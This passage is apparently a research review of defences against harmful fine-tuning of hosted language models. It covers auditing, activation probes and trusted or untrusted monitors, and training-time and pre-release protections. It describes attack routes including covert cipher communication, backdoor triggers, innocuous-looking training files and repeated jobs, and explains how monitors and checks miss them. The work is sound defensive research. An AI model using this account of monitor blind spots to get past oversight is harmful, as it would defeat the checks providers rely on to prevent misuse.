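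*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares a model's internal activations before and after training, and filters out changes that reflect only style. When 1% of the training examples were harmful, every contaminated model scored above every clean one across four model architectures, and the method flagged no benign models. Parekh found that harm showed up in the generated text only above 7.5% contamination. The paper's conclusion that no check on outputs can detect harm below that level is too general. One of the eight harmful models in Egler and colleagues' study was also trained on 1% harmful examples, and suitable questions did bring out harmful answers.

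Other methods start from how fine-tuning changed the model's weights. *Watch the Weights* and *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* both report that newly learned behaviour concentrates in a few directions of that change, which a provider can extract without knowing what to look for. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that turns the effect of a dataset into readable text. In one trial, the method recovered harmful instructions from covert training data.

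It is still unclear whether examining a model's internals works better than questioning it carefully. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models over many tasks, then searches their answers for content that only the fine-tuned model keeps repeating. Using internal activations to choose the tasks worked no better. In *AuditBench*, too, the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's text. On the same benchmark, however, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter scored 59%, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison.

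### Trusted and untrusted monitors

If a harmful model passes every check, the provider still hosts it and can monitor what people ask it to do. At least at OpenAI, this monitoring will matter for longer than the checks on new fine-tuning jobs, because existing fine-tuned models will stay available until the company retires their base models.

Monitoring a model in use only requires recognising harmful exchanges, so it can work even when the model no longer refuses. Cao and colleagues found that the information needed to recognise them often remains after refusals are lost.

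A provider can check requests and answers with a separate model that the customer has never trained, which researchers call a trusted monitor. This monitor may be unable to interpret text that the fine-tuned model has learned to interpret. The provider can instead use the fine-tuned model itself to judge whether a request is harmful. This untrusted monitor can interpret whatever the training taught it to, but the same training may have made its judgements unreliable.

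A third option is a probe like those that Cao and colleagues used. As the model processes a request, it produces a long list of activations h at each layer. The probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If p exceeds a threshold, the provider blocks the request or sends it for review. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this as the main attraction, because monitors that read text can add considerable delay and expense.

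### A benchmark for probes

In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025) compared these monitors on covert communication, a kind of misuse in which a model learns to exchange harmful content in a form that filters do not recognise. Their benchmark, CIFR, consists of versions of Llama-3.1-70B fine-tuned for either honest or covert use. They trained one probe on activations from several models of each kind, then tested it on new prompts and on models left out of its training. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent, with "seen" marking variants included in the probe's training and "unseen" marking those left out.

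| Monitor | Honest models | Covert, seen variants | Covert, unseen variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.6–100 | 100 | 96.8–99.5 |
| Fine-tuned model itself (untrusted) | 86.0–99.9 | 87.4–99.9 | 88.5–99.7 |
| Separate model (trusted) | 83.0–99.7 | 45.8–100 | 80.7–100 |
| OpenAI moderation | 65.9–99.8 | 0 | 0–0.2 |

The probe averaged over 99% on covert requests. Its lowest score was 96.8%, on an unseen variant, and it scored 99.5% on a family of variants absent from its training. The trusted and untrusted monitors did very well on most variants but poorly on a few, even though they had instructions to look for covert messages. When the researchers trained the probe on plain text alone, it did poorly on covert requests, and adding a single family of covert variants to its training brought most of the improvement.

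Harmfulness also showed up along more than one direction in the model's activations. When the researchers removed the direction a probe relied on and fitted a new probe to what remained, the new one was just as accurate. They could repeat this about 100 times without losing accuracy. Any single probe might therefore miss harm that shows up along another direction, but a provider could run several different ones.

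The accuracy figures give little information about false alarms. Youstra and colleagues describe the false positive rates only as low to moderate, depending on the threshold. The covert models also received only harmful requests, so a probe that flagged every covert message, harmless or not, would have scored 100% on them. With honest models, the probe also separated harmful from harmless plain text, so it detects more than odd formatting. But these results do not establish the paper's suggestion that it recognises harm independently of form. This limitation may matter little to a provider, since few honest customers communicate covertly.

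A larger gap is the misuse that Davies and colleagues described, in which the training data and the model's answers both look harmless. Youstra and colleagues did not train or test their probe on this kind of misuse, and a probe for harmful content may detect little when no single answer contains any. They also did not test the probe against people who know about it and train a model to avoid it.

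### Probes in production

Anthropic has tested probes on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe screens every exchange. If it flags one, a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier model and decides whether to refuse. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they only send the exchange to the second.

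In a trial alongside the live service, Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier the team had started from. Testers spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found no single method that drew detailed answers to all the target questions. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) applies probes to cyber misuse, where the harm may emerge only over a long series of actions. Both are good evidence that monitoring can work at scale. But Anthropic's system guarded the company's own models, whereas fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads.

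Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the effect of that change. He trained probes on two small models, then altered the models without retraining the probes. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA or a variant of it, but in at most 3.3% of cases after compression. Probes for refusal degraded much less than those for harmful requests or private data. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the models but had moved. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that standard probes on a 3-billion-parameter model lost 8 to 10 points of AUROC after refusal training. Youstra and colleagues' probe may have degraded less because they trained it on several fine-tuned versions at once.

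Duan's repair runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and learns a correction that maps the new activations back onto the old ones. Judged by AUROC, it succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it. But AUROC ignores the threshold. If fine-tuning raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, while many more harmless requests cross the threshold.

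In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw this happen when they replaced one public model with an updated version and kept the old probe and threshold. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. On a million harmless requests, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to about 151,000. A correction like Duan's preserved the ranking but often left the false positive rate far from its target.

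The simple remedy is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and move the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. This brought the rate back to target in all nine cases of Shire and Kim's first round. A fine-tuning provider would have to do this for every customer's model, using prompts that resemble that customer's traffic but come from a source the customer does not control.

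## What it costs to preserve refusal while a customer's model is trained

Because the provider runs the training, it can change the procedure to try to keep refusal from weakening, as well as having auditors and monitors look for a harmful model afterward. Any downside of changing the procedure falls mainly on the customer, whose model may learn less of the task.

### Task loss plus a penalty

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the task loss L_task(θ), which measures how badly a model with weights θ predicts the answers in the customer's file. Many protective methods add a penalty:

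L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β · D(θ, θ₀).

Here θ₀ is the safe model's weights before the customer's training, D measures how much the new model differs from the safe one, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. In a common version, D is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on the customer's examples. If the provider trains an adapter, it can get the safe model's predictions by switching the adapter off, so the penalty needs little extra memory.

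Setting β to 0 removes the penalty for moving away from the original model, so training goes on as usual. As β becomes very large, the penalty for any change outweighs the improvement on the customer's data, and the customer gets back the original model, which still refuses but has learned nothing from the training.

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on school maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of supplying them. Without a penalty, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a penalty, it reached 87.7% at β = 0.1 and 78.3% at β = 0.3. At β = 1 it fell to 61.3%, lower than before training.

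A small example shows why tuning β may not be enough. Suppose the customer's file pulls the model one unit in a direction u that improves the task and one unit in a direction r that weakens refusal. If the penalty covers both directions equally, training minimises

½(1 − u)² + ½(1 − r)² + ½β(u² + r²),

and the minimum lies at u = r = 1/(1 + β). With β = 9, the model keeps a tenth of the damage but also only a tenth of the improvement. If the penalty covers r alone, the model keeps a tenth of the damage and all of the improvement. A provider therefore needs a penalty that singles out refusal.

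### Distance is a poor measure of harm

The distance between a model's old and new weights does not distinguish harmful training from harmless training. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples while penalizing that distance. Between the 60th and the 600th training step, the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful-response rate rose from 8% to 73%. Harmless training on film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so a limit tight enough to stop the harmful training would also have stopped the harmless training.

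Penalising changes in predictions works better, but it can also block changes that a customer wants. Kaczér and colleagues built a set of algebra exercises in which the operators swap meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% on the three swapped versions. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the model scored 0 or 1%, the same as before training. The original model assigns almost no probability to correct answers in the new notation or to helpful answers to harmful requests, so the penalty strongly discourages learning either.

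The same penalty did not hurt performance on questions in Faroese, another task on which the model initially scored zero. After training, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues do not establish how many real tasks resemble the swapped algebra.

### Mixing in selected safety examples

A provider can also leave the training objective unchanged and add good examples to the customer's file. Kaczér and colleagues recommend a method for choosing those examples.

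1. The provider takes a large public set of harmless questions with good answers.
2. It computes how poorly an aligned model predicts each answer (its loss), and the average loss of several models that the provider has deliberately misaligned on other subjects.
3. It ranks the examples by the relative gap, (misaligned loss − aligned loss) / (aligned loss + ε), where the small number ε keeps very low losses from dominating. A large gap marks an answer that a misaligned model finds unnatural.
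4. It drops refusals, because they made the trained model's other answers less coherent.
5. It spreads the top examples through the customer's file, adding 5% to its length.

This was tested on emergent misalignment, with files of bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected examples cut misaligned answers to general questions by 94.3% on average, compared with about 87% for randomly chosen ones. The selected examples also left fewer incoherent answers (13% against 18%). In the 32-billion-parameter version, the advantage was smaller (roughly 87% against 82%), and random examples did slightly better on two of the four subjects.

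Performance on the customer's task hardly fell, with scores on the algebra exercises and Faroese questions ranging from 1.8 points below ordinary fine-tuning to 6.1 points above it. In a separate reinforcement learning test, mixing in random safe examples did not slow the learning of maths either. Another method steers the model towards an "evil" direction during training so that its weights don't need to move that way. It had prevented misalignment very well elsewhere, but in this test it left accuracy at 66% or lower.

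Kaczér and colleagues also counted it as a success if the model still learned the bad behaviour within the subject it was trained on, as a stand-in for a narrow change that a customer might want. With the selected examples, a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to 52% of medical questions, the same as without protection, compared with 36% under the KL penalty. This is useful evidence that the selected examples do not block learning in general, although a provider is unlikely to want to host a model that gives bad medical advice.

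The 94.3% also comes from the standard questions, which can miss the conditional misalignment that Mai and Kaczér found after similar training. The experiment provides little evidence about refusal because the selected examples contained no refusals and the tests contained no harmful requests.

### Protecting a few words

Wang and colleagues found that about 50 tokens account for much of a model's refusing, and they used this finding to develop a training method called PACT. PACT keeps the penalty but applies it only to those tokens, with more weight on the more important ones. At each position in a training answer, it compares the probabilities that the customer's model and the safe model assign to words such as "cannot", and penalises the difference.

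The comparison is less reliable when the file contains harmful examples. Both models predict each word from the text before it, and after a harmful question and half a harmful answer, even the safe model no longer predicts a refusal. PACT therefore blends in a second set of predictions, which the safe model makes without the question. These predictions get the most weight over the first words of the answer and less after that.

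In the main tests, 10% of each training file was harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning on any of the three tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful responses to about 95% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. PACT lowered that rate to 29.5% for school maths, 20.5% for film reviews and 13.5% for news topics, compared with 7% for the original model. Task accuracy fell by 0.8, 3.1 and 0.8 points, respectively. On three other models trained on maths, the harmful-response rate was between 0 and 14.5%.

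The paper's breakdown shows that the 50 safety tokens contribute less than its title suggests. On news topics, the rate was 73% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Blending in the predictions made without the question then cut it to 10.5%. The last refinement, fading, raised the rate to 13.5% but improved accuracy by 0.4 points.

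Wang and colleagues also tried adding 500 safe examples to a file with 500 harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 84.5% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 1% under PACT, though it was 3 points more accurate on the task. The safe examples were not selected the way Kaczér and colleagues propose, so the result shows only that adding safe data does not guarantee that a model will keep refusing.

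PACT takes 1.6 times as long as ordinary training and uses 1.8 times as much memory. It also reduces accuracy for honest customers. When the news file contained no harmful data, training on it did little to increase harmful responses. PACT lowered the harmful-response rate from 8% to 6%, but accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.6%.

### Giving suspect examples less weight

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, reduce the influence of harmful examples without removing them. Their method first hardens the model before any customer trains it, so that harmful examples produce only weak updates. During the customer's training, it then gives each example x with answer y a score

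s = log [ p(y | x) / p(refusal | x) ],

where p is the probability under the model in training. The score is low if the model would rather refuse than give the answer in the file. Within each small batch of examples, the weights are proportional to exp(s).

Suppose a batch holds two ordinary examples with a score of 2 and a harmful one with a score of −2. Standard training would give each example a third of the influence. The weighted version gives the ordinary examples 49.5% each and the harmful one 0.9%. As the model learns the customer's task, the scores of ordinary examples rise, which widens the gap.

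With 20% harmful data, this lowered Llama-2-7B's average harmful-response rate over four tasks from 33.6% to 7.0%, and task performance rose from 62.6 to 63.5. The harmful-response rate ended below 1.5% on film reviews, news and maths, but it was still 24.2% on general instructions, where task performance fell by 3.3 points.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the hardening. On maths, hardening alone raised accuracy from 10.9% to 16.0% and nearly halved the harmful-response rate, to 13.0%. Adding the weights cut that rate to 4.4% but lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A further term in the hardening, which trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful update, brought the rate to 1.2% and accuracy to 15.1%.

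Hardening took 5.8 hours, compared with one hour for standard safety training, but the provider does it only once. Each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, an increase of 77%. Nguyen and colleagues call this overhead minimal in one place and particularly concerning in another. A provider with thousands of jobs would probably find it concerning. Nguyen and colleagues also report that the protection weakens at high learning rates, which a provider can prevent by capping the rate.

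### Repairing the model afterwards

A provider can also repair the customer's model after training instead of changing the training itself. Older repairs add a fixed correction to the weights and let the provider choose its strength, which brings back the problem of choosing β. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these repairs, RESTA, on two customers' models. As the correction's strength increased, safe answers from a malicious customer's model rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the score of an honest customer's dialogue summaries fell from 50.4 to 6.3.

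TRACE aims to learn a better correction in advance. The provider first trains a copy of its model briefly on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, as a malicious customer might. It then freezes the copy and trains an adapter so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still perform ordinary tasks. These steps repeat, and because the copy becomes more damaged each round, the adapter learns to work at many levels of damage. Finally, the provider adds the same adapter to every customer's model.

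The repetition is essential. The full method brought safe answers to 100%, but an adapter trained only on the undamaged model brought them to 16%, and one trained only on the most damaged copy to 9%. When the researchers left ordinary tasks out of either step, the repaired model could only repeat certain tokens.

TRACE was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B after training that changed all their weights. When the training files were wholly harmful, it raised the share of safe answers from 2–18% to 100% in all six cases. When the files mixed harmful and ordinary data, the share reached 94–100%. Scores for summaries, database queries and maths stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired models' scores, and general knowledge scores fell by 0.3 points. Learning the adapter took 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

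In the same tests, the one-example repair from Zhang and colleagues did much worse than in their own paper. It restored Llama completely after one kind of harmful training, but after another kind with 1,000 examples, only 13% of Llama's answers and 2% of Qwen's were safe. How well a quick repair works may therefore depend on how the model was damaged.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. The adapter learned to answer every harmful request with the same refusal sentence, and nobody has checked whether it also refuses borderline requests that the original model would have answered. Tests on summaries and maths would not reveal this. The researchers also exclude customers who submit many jobs in search of one that escapes the repair, because they think this would be too expensive. That is doubtful for short files, which are cheap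 to train on.

### Whether protection lasts through long training

A customer may ask for many passes through its training file, and a penalty that preserves refusal for three passes may fail after thirty. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for up to 50 passes on a file with 10% harmful data. Within ten passes, harmful-response rates under established defences rose above 30%. They attribute this to the many ways a large model can satisfy a constraint and still learn the harmful behaviour.

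Their own method stayed safe for all 50. It takes a few harmful questions, eight in the main tests, and records the safe model's final internal state at the end of each, immediately before it chooses the first word of its answer. They call these questions anchors. During the customer's training, a penalty keeps the states for the anchors close to the recorded ones:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + β · average of ‖h_θ(x′) − h_θ₀(x′)‖² over the anchors x′,

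where h is the final state. The location matters a great deal. With the same penalty at the second of 32 layers, the harmful-response rate was 76.8%, and at the 30th it was 55.9%, because the later layers could undo its effect. At the last layer it was 5.8%.

Over four tasks with 20 passes, the average rate fell from 70.7% to 5.7%, while task performance barely changed, from 78.1 to 78.2. This required 7% more computation. The choice of β also mattered less than with a penalty on all predictions. On film reviews, raising β from 0 to 50 lowered the rate from 67.8% to 5.8% and accuracy from 94.6% to 94.2%. At a β of 200, accuracy was still 92.9%. A very large penalty on moving eight states leaves the model fairly free to learn about film reviews, as in the example where the penalty covers r alone.

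One anchor worked nearly as well as eight, which is further evidence for a common refusal mechanism. The method also worked when harmful answers depended on a planted trigger, keeping the rate of such answers to 4.7%, compared with 65.7% under ordinary training. But the recorded state directly determines only the first word of an answer, so the method still relies on the shallow safety training that Qi and colleagues described.

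Lu and colleagues did not test Antibody, PACT or TRACE, so their results do not show that those methods collapse. In its own test, Antibody kept the harmful-response rate below 10% for up to 100 training passes. TRACE was tested with 5 to 30 passes, and at least 98.7% of answers were safe after training on entirely harmful data. Wang and colleagues used only three passes in PACT's main tests.

### Why the figures do not make a ranking

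The same defence can perform well in one paper's tests and poorly in another's. With Booster, an older way of hardening a model in advance, models gave harmful responses an average of 19% of the time in Nguyen and colleagues' tests and 62% in Lu and colleagues' tests. Qi and colleagues' method, which protects the first few words of an answer, raised Llama's maths score from 82.8% to 88.0% in Lu and colleagues' tests. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it kept Qwen at 56%, its score before any training, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 81.7%. A survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues (not the TRACE team) tested defences under uniform conditions and also found that a defence's effect depends on the model and its earlier safety training.

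The table below therefore describes each method against its own baseline. Differences between rows may come from the tests.

| Method | Stage | Extra computation | Safety gained | Effect on the task | Misuse tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected safety examples | Training data | 5% more data, plus scoring once | Misaligned answers cut by 94.3% (7B model) | −1.8 to +6.1 points | Bad advice and insecure code |
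| PACT | During training | 1.6× time, 1.8× memory | Harmful responses from about 95% to 13.5–29.5% (Qwen) | −0.8 to −3.1 points (Qwen) | Files with up to 30% harmful data |
| Antibody | Before and during training | 4.8 hours once, 0.2 hours per job | Harmful responses from 33.6% to 7.0% | +0.9 points on average, −3.3 at worst | Files with up to 25% harmful data |
| TRACE | After training | 21 minutes once, 0.4 seconds per job | Harmful responses from 80–99% to 0–6% | Within 1.7 points | Wholly harmful and mixed files |
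| Safety Anchor | During training | 7% more | Harmful responses from 70.7% to 5.7% | +0.1 points on average | Files with up to 30% harmful data, planted trigger |

Nearly all this misuse involves examples that are openly harmful or plainly bad, and most of the methods need some such signal to work. Antibody, for instance, gives an example little weight only if the model would prefer to refuse it, so a harmful file of innocent-looking examples could keep its full influence on training.

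### Must safety and customisation conflict?

A strong version of the case against patching holds that every gain in safety must make the language model worse at the customer's task. In the simple model from the start of this section, let w be the change the customer wants, r the direction that weakens refusal, both of length 1, and c the cosine of the angle between them. If the provider blocks all movement along r, the language model can still move by w − cr. With a task loss of ½‖x − w‖², where x is the change actually made, training lowers the loss from ½ to ½c² instead of to zero. The customer therefore loses a share c² of the possible improvement, so the claim holds in this model unless c = 0. That share is 1% when c = 0.1 and 81% when c = 0.9.

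Classifying news, solving maths problems and writing database queries seem to lie near the harmless end. They require no change in what the model refuses, and the better methods lower accuracy on them by at most about three points, sometimes by no measurable amount. The strong claim is therefore false for many ordinary customers. For them, the drawbacks are mostly extra computation and a small, uneven loss of accuracy, which a provider could reasonably accept.

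Some customers legitimately need fewer refusals, such as a security firm whose model must discuss working malware. The change they want lies largely along r, so c is close to 1 and the goals do conflict. PACT would keep the probability of "cannot" high on exactly the questions the firm wants answered. Antibody would give the firm's most important examples almost no weight, and TRACE would add the refusals back after training. None of the five studies trained a model for such a customer, so the small losses in those studies do not apply to this case.

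The evidence that Safety Anchor doesn't impair ordinary tasks has the same limit. In the safe model, the average distance from the anchor was 2.5 for harmful questions and 6.8 for harmless text, but the harmless text was film reviews. A toxicologist's question about a fatal dose would probably be much closer.

The conflict would be milder if a provider could relax refusal on one subject and keep it on the others. The evidence that this is possible is mixed. A single anchor can protect many subjects, which suggests that refusals on different subjects change together. But Zhang and colleagues' one-example repairs did not carry over equally well from every subject, and Kaczér and colleagues' selected examples removed broad misalignment while leaving the narrow kind in place. A provider could try training on permitted answers about malware together with refusals on other harmful subjects. Even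 if that worked, an attacker could submit the same file that a security firm would, and the provider would have to tell them apart by checking who each customer is.

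## Why a fix built for known routes leaves others open

Verifying customers' identities would reduce the number of people who could misuse a fine-tuning service, but the provider would still have to handle whatever the remaining customers submitted. Its fixes will mostly be based on jobs that it or outside researchers have already seen.

Each job that a fine-tuning service permits combines an acceptable file, a base model and a length of training. The provider has closed every route only if every permitted job produces a model that still refuses, or no model. A malicious customer needs only one permitted job after which the model no longer refuses.

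Random testing does little to settle whether such a job exists. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but someone who searches for it deliberately may find it much sooner. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Most published defences against manipulated inputs had failed soon after publication, and they concluded that resisting known attacks is necessary but not sufficient.

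This asymmetry determines how much a provider has to prove, but it does not show that every defence has a gap. Experiments would have to test that.

### Protections built in before customers arrive

Defences that harden a model before any customer trains it are a good test case, because their designers must decide in advance what an attack will look like. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, compared fifteen of these defences and found two strategies. Twelve use anchoring, which tries to stop later training from teaching the model harmful behaviour. The other three use self-destruction, which allows harmful training but makes the model lose its general abilities, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

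Each method starts from standard safety training, whose loss L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and does well on ordinary tasks. It then adds a term to this loss. Zloczower and colleagues sort the added terms into four loss templates, and one method combines two of them, information removal and look-ahead.

| Template | What the training adds | Methods | What the protection covers |
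|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | Keeps L_align(θ + δ) low for the worst small shift δ | 6 | Shifts up to the chosen size |
| Information removal | Raises the loss on harmful answers and scrambles the activations behind them | 1 | The activations the model had at the time |
| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and penalises a bad result at the new weights θ′ | 5 | Attacks like the simulated one, and about as long |
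| Coupling | Makes progress on harmful data worsen ordinary tasks | 2 | The link that this training created |

The boundaries between these categories are loose. For instance, the paper's table lists Antibody's hardening stage under look-ahead, but the text also describes it as related to the robust-region methods.

Vaccine and Booster show how such a term limits what a method protects against. Vaccine, a robust-region method, works on the model's internal activations h. At each step of safety training, it finds the direction g in which the safety loss rises fastest, moves the activations a fixed distance to h + ρg/‖g‖, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster, a look-ahead method, simulates a single training step of length ε towards harmful behaviour and penalises the model if that step makes much progress. ρ and ε therefore set the size of the attack that each method prepares for.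 A real fine-tuning job can take thousands of steps, and neither loss measures how the model behaves at the weights the job will reach.

Protection may still extend beyond the cases the designers modelled, much as training on a single refusal can restore refusal on many subjects. How far it extends depends on the model, and the designers cannot determine this from the loss.

### Six defences under longer training

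Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences, covering every template except information removal, to four open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each defended model on openly harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through the data and included 21 measurements. A judge model rated the usefulness of answers to 1,000 harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, and 600 multiple-choice questions tested general ability.

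In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end of training than at release. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference there.

Other runs at the highest learning rate turned out differently.

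| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA is a robust-region method that gives extra weight to the safety examples a model forgets most easily. On Zephyr, it kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates, the one clear exception in the study. But the defended Zephyr started with an average accuracy of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original, and every honest customer would start from that weaker model. On Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise, but the attacker's model scored about as well as guessing on the ability questions. That is a partial success, since a malicious customer presumably wants a capable model.

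Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination only once and used only one harmful dataset. They also point out that they trained for only three passes, so even VAA on Zephyr might fail with more training.

*CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the only self-destruction method in the table. The method simulates one harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to answer everything with the word "error". Harmful fine-tuning should push the model towards that collapsed state, while ordinary fine-tuning should not trigger the trap. In the paper's own tests on Gemma2-9B, after fine-tuning on wholly harmful files, 5.2% of responses were harmful on average, compared with 39.4% without the trap. Average accuracy on three ordinary tasks stayed within 0.7 points of the unprotected models.

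Even in those tests, protection weakened as the files grew. The rate of harmful responses was 2.5% after training on 300 harmful examples and 11.3% after 500, the largest file tested. Zloczower and colleagues used 9,000 examples, and on Zephyr the trap lowered the general ability of the attacker's model by only about seven points. The two papers used different models and scores, but the results of both suggest that the trap works best against attacks close to the one it simulated.

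CTRAP also makes the provider's safety training take 2.8 times as long, with about 3.5 times as much GPU memory-time (memory used multiplied by hours) and an extra 6.72 GB of memory. The provider runs this training once for each model, and customers' jobs take no longer. But if a new route requires a redesigned trap, the provider has to run it again.

### Combining two known fixes

A provider with two partial fixes might hope that they cover more together than either does alone. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) merged Vaccine and Booster into one procedure, which takes about four times as much computation per step as ordinary safety training. They applied it to Llama-2-7B, then trained the model on 500 harmful examples.

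Before the harmful training, all versions refused all ten test requests. Afterwards, the Booster version refused five, the Vaccine version three and the hybrid two. But the hybrid's answers received the lowest harm score from OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals.

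The evidence for that trade-off is weak. With only ten requests, the difference between two refusals and five is not statistically significant, and the same hybrid refused four in a second run. The researchers also did not test an undefended model, so the figures don't show how much any of the three defences helped. Still, the results give a provider no reason to assume that combining two fixes adds their protection together.

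### How much changes when the provider hosts the model

The most important objection to a pessimistic reading of these results is that Zloczower and colleagues studied open-weight models. In that setting, the attacker chooses the data, the training method and the length of training, and the defender can do nothing after release. A host controls most of these things and can cap the amount of training, inspect the training file, change its defences between jobs and withdraw a finished model.

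A cap can make a weak defence useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They searched for the version of each attack that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same scale from 0 to 1, and none of the defences they later built withstood full-strength attacks either.

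They then limited the attack to 64 training steps and a file with 2% harmful data, tuned two defences for those conditions, and searched again for the best attack within the limits. Tuning lowered harmfulness under Booster from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Under a version of TAR, another look-ahead defence, tuning lowered harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. Without the limits, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 under each of these defences, tuned or not. Much of the protection therefore came from the limits, and a host can impose at least one of them.

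The limit on steps is easy to enforce, although it affects honest customers too. If each step uses eight examples, a customer with 50 examples and three passes needs 19 steps, which is well within the limit, but a customer with 5,000 examples needs 625 steps for a single pass. The provider would also have to count steps across successive jobs, because a customer could otherwise continue training a finished model in another job. The 2% limit is harder to enforce because it depends on how well the provider's data screen recognises harmful examples.

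A host can also apply protection during training, so it need not rely only on what it built in beforehand. Zloczower and colleagues left out the second half of Antibody because it needs a provider in control of training. Hosting alone does not prevent the erosion of refusals, since Lu and colleagues assumed a hosted service and found that older defences still failed. But their own penalty, which the provider applies at every step, survived long training, at least on the kind of harmful data they tested.

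Other controls work outside the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rates twenty ways of governing AI models in use. The ratings are based on vendors' documents and do not measure how well any control works. According to Ansari, fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, but separate moderation, rate limits and account suspension can persist. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that the developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent controls. The host's greater control also brings greater responsibility, and *Surgery* (2026) places the whole duty of ensuring safety on the provider, which may be legally liable if it fails.

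Once a developer has released a model's weights, it also loses the ability to respond to new attacks on that model. A host that learns of a new route can still respond, both in the next job and in models it has already trained. The 72 runs are therefore a poor forecast for a well-run hosted service, whose defences need not wear away in the same way.

The asymmetry remains despite this objection. Inspection helps only if the provider recognises a job as malicious, and withdrawing the model helps only after someone notices its behaviour, by which point it may have answered many harmful requests. Hosting does make the malicious customer's task harder, because a single job has to get past the data screen, the protected training, the final test and the monitoring. The added difficulty is greater if these layers miss different jobs than if they all miss the same ones.

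### Checks that miss the same jobs

If two checks each miss 10% of harmful jobs and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the misses tend to coincide, the joint rate is higher. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ with correlation ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each check misses 10% of harmful jobs and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.055, or 5.5%, of harmful jobs. The second check is still worth having, but it catches only 45% of what the first one missed, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

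In a fine-tuning service, misses are likely to be correlated because the data screen and the standard test of the finished model both look for harmful text. A file of harmless-looking examples that changes the model's behaviour only in an unusual setting can pass both. The 5.5% is also an average over some mixture of jobs, so a malicious customer who finds a kind of job that both checks always miss will succeed every time.

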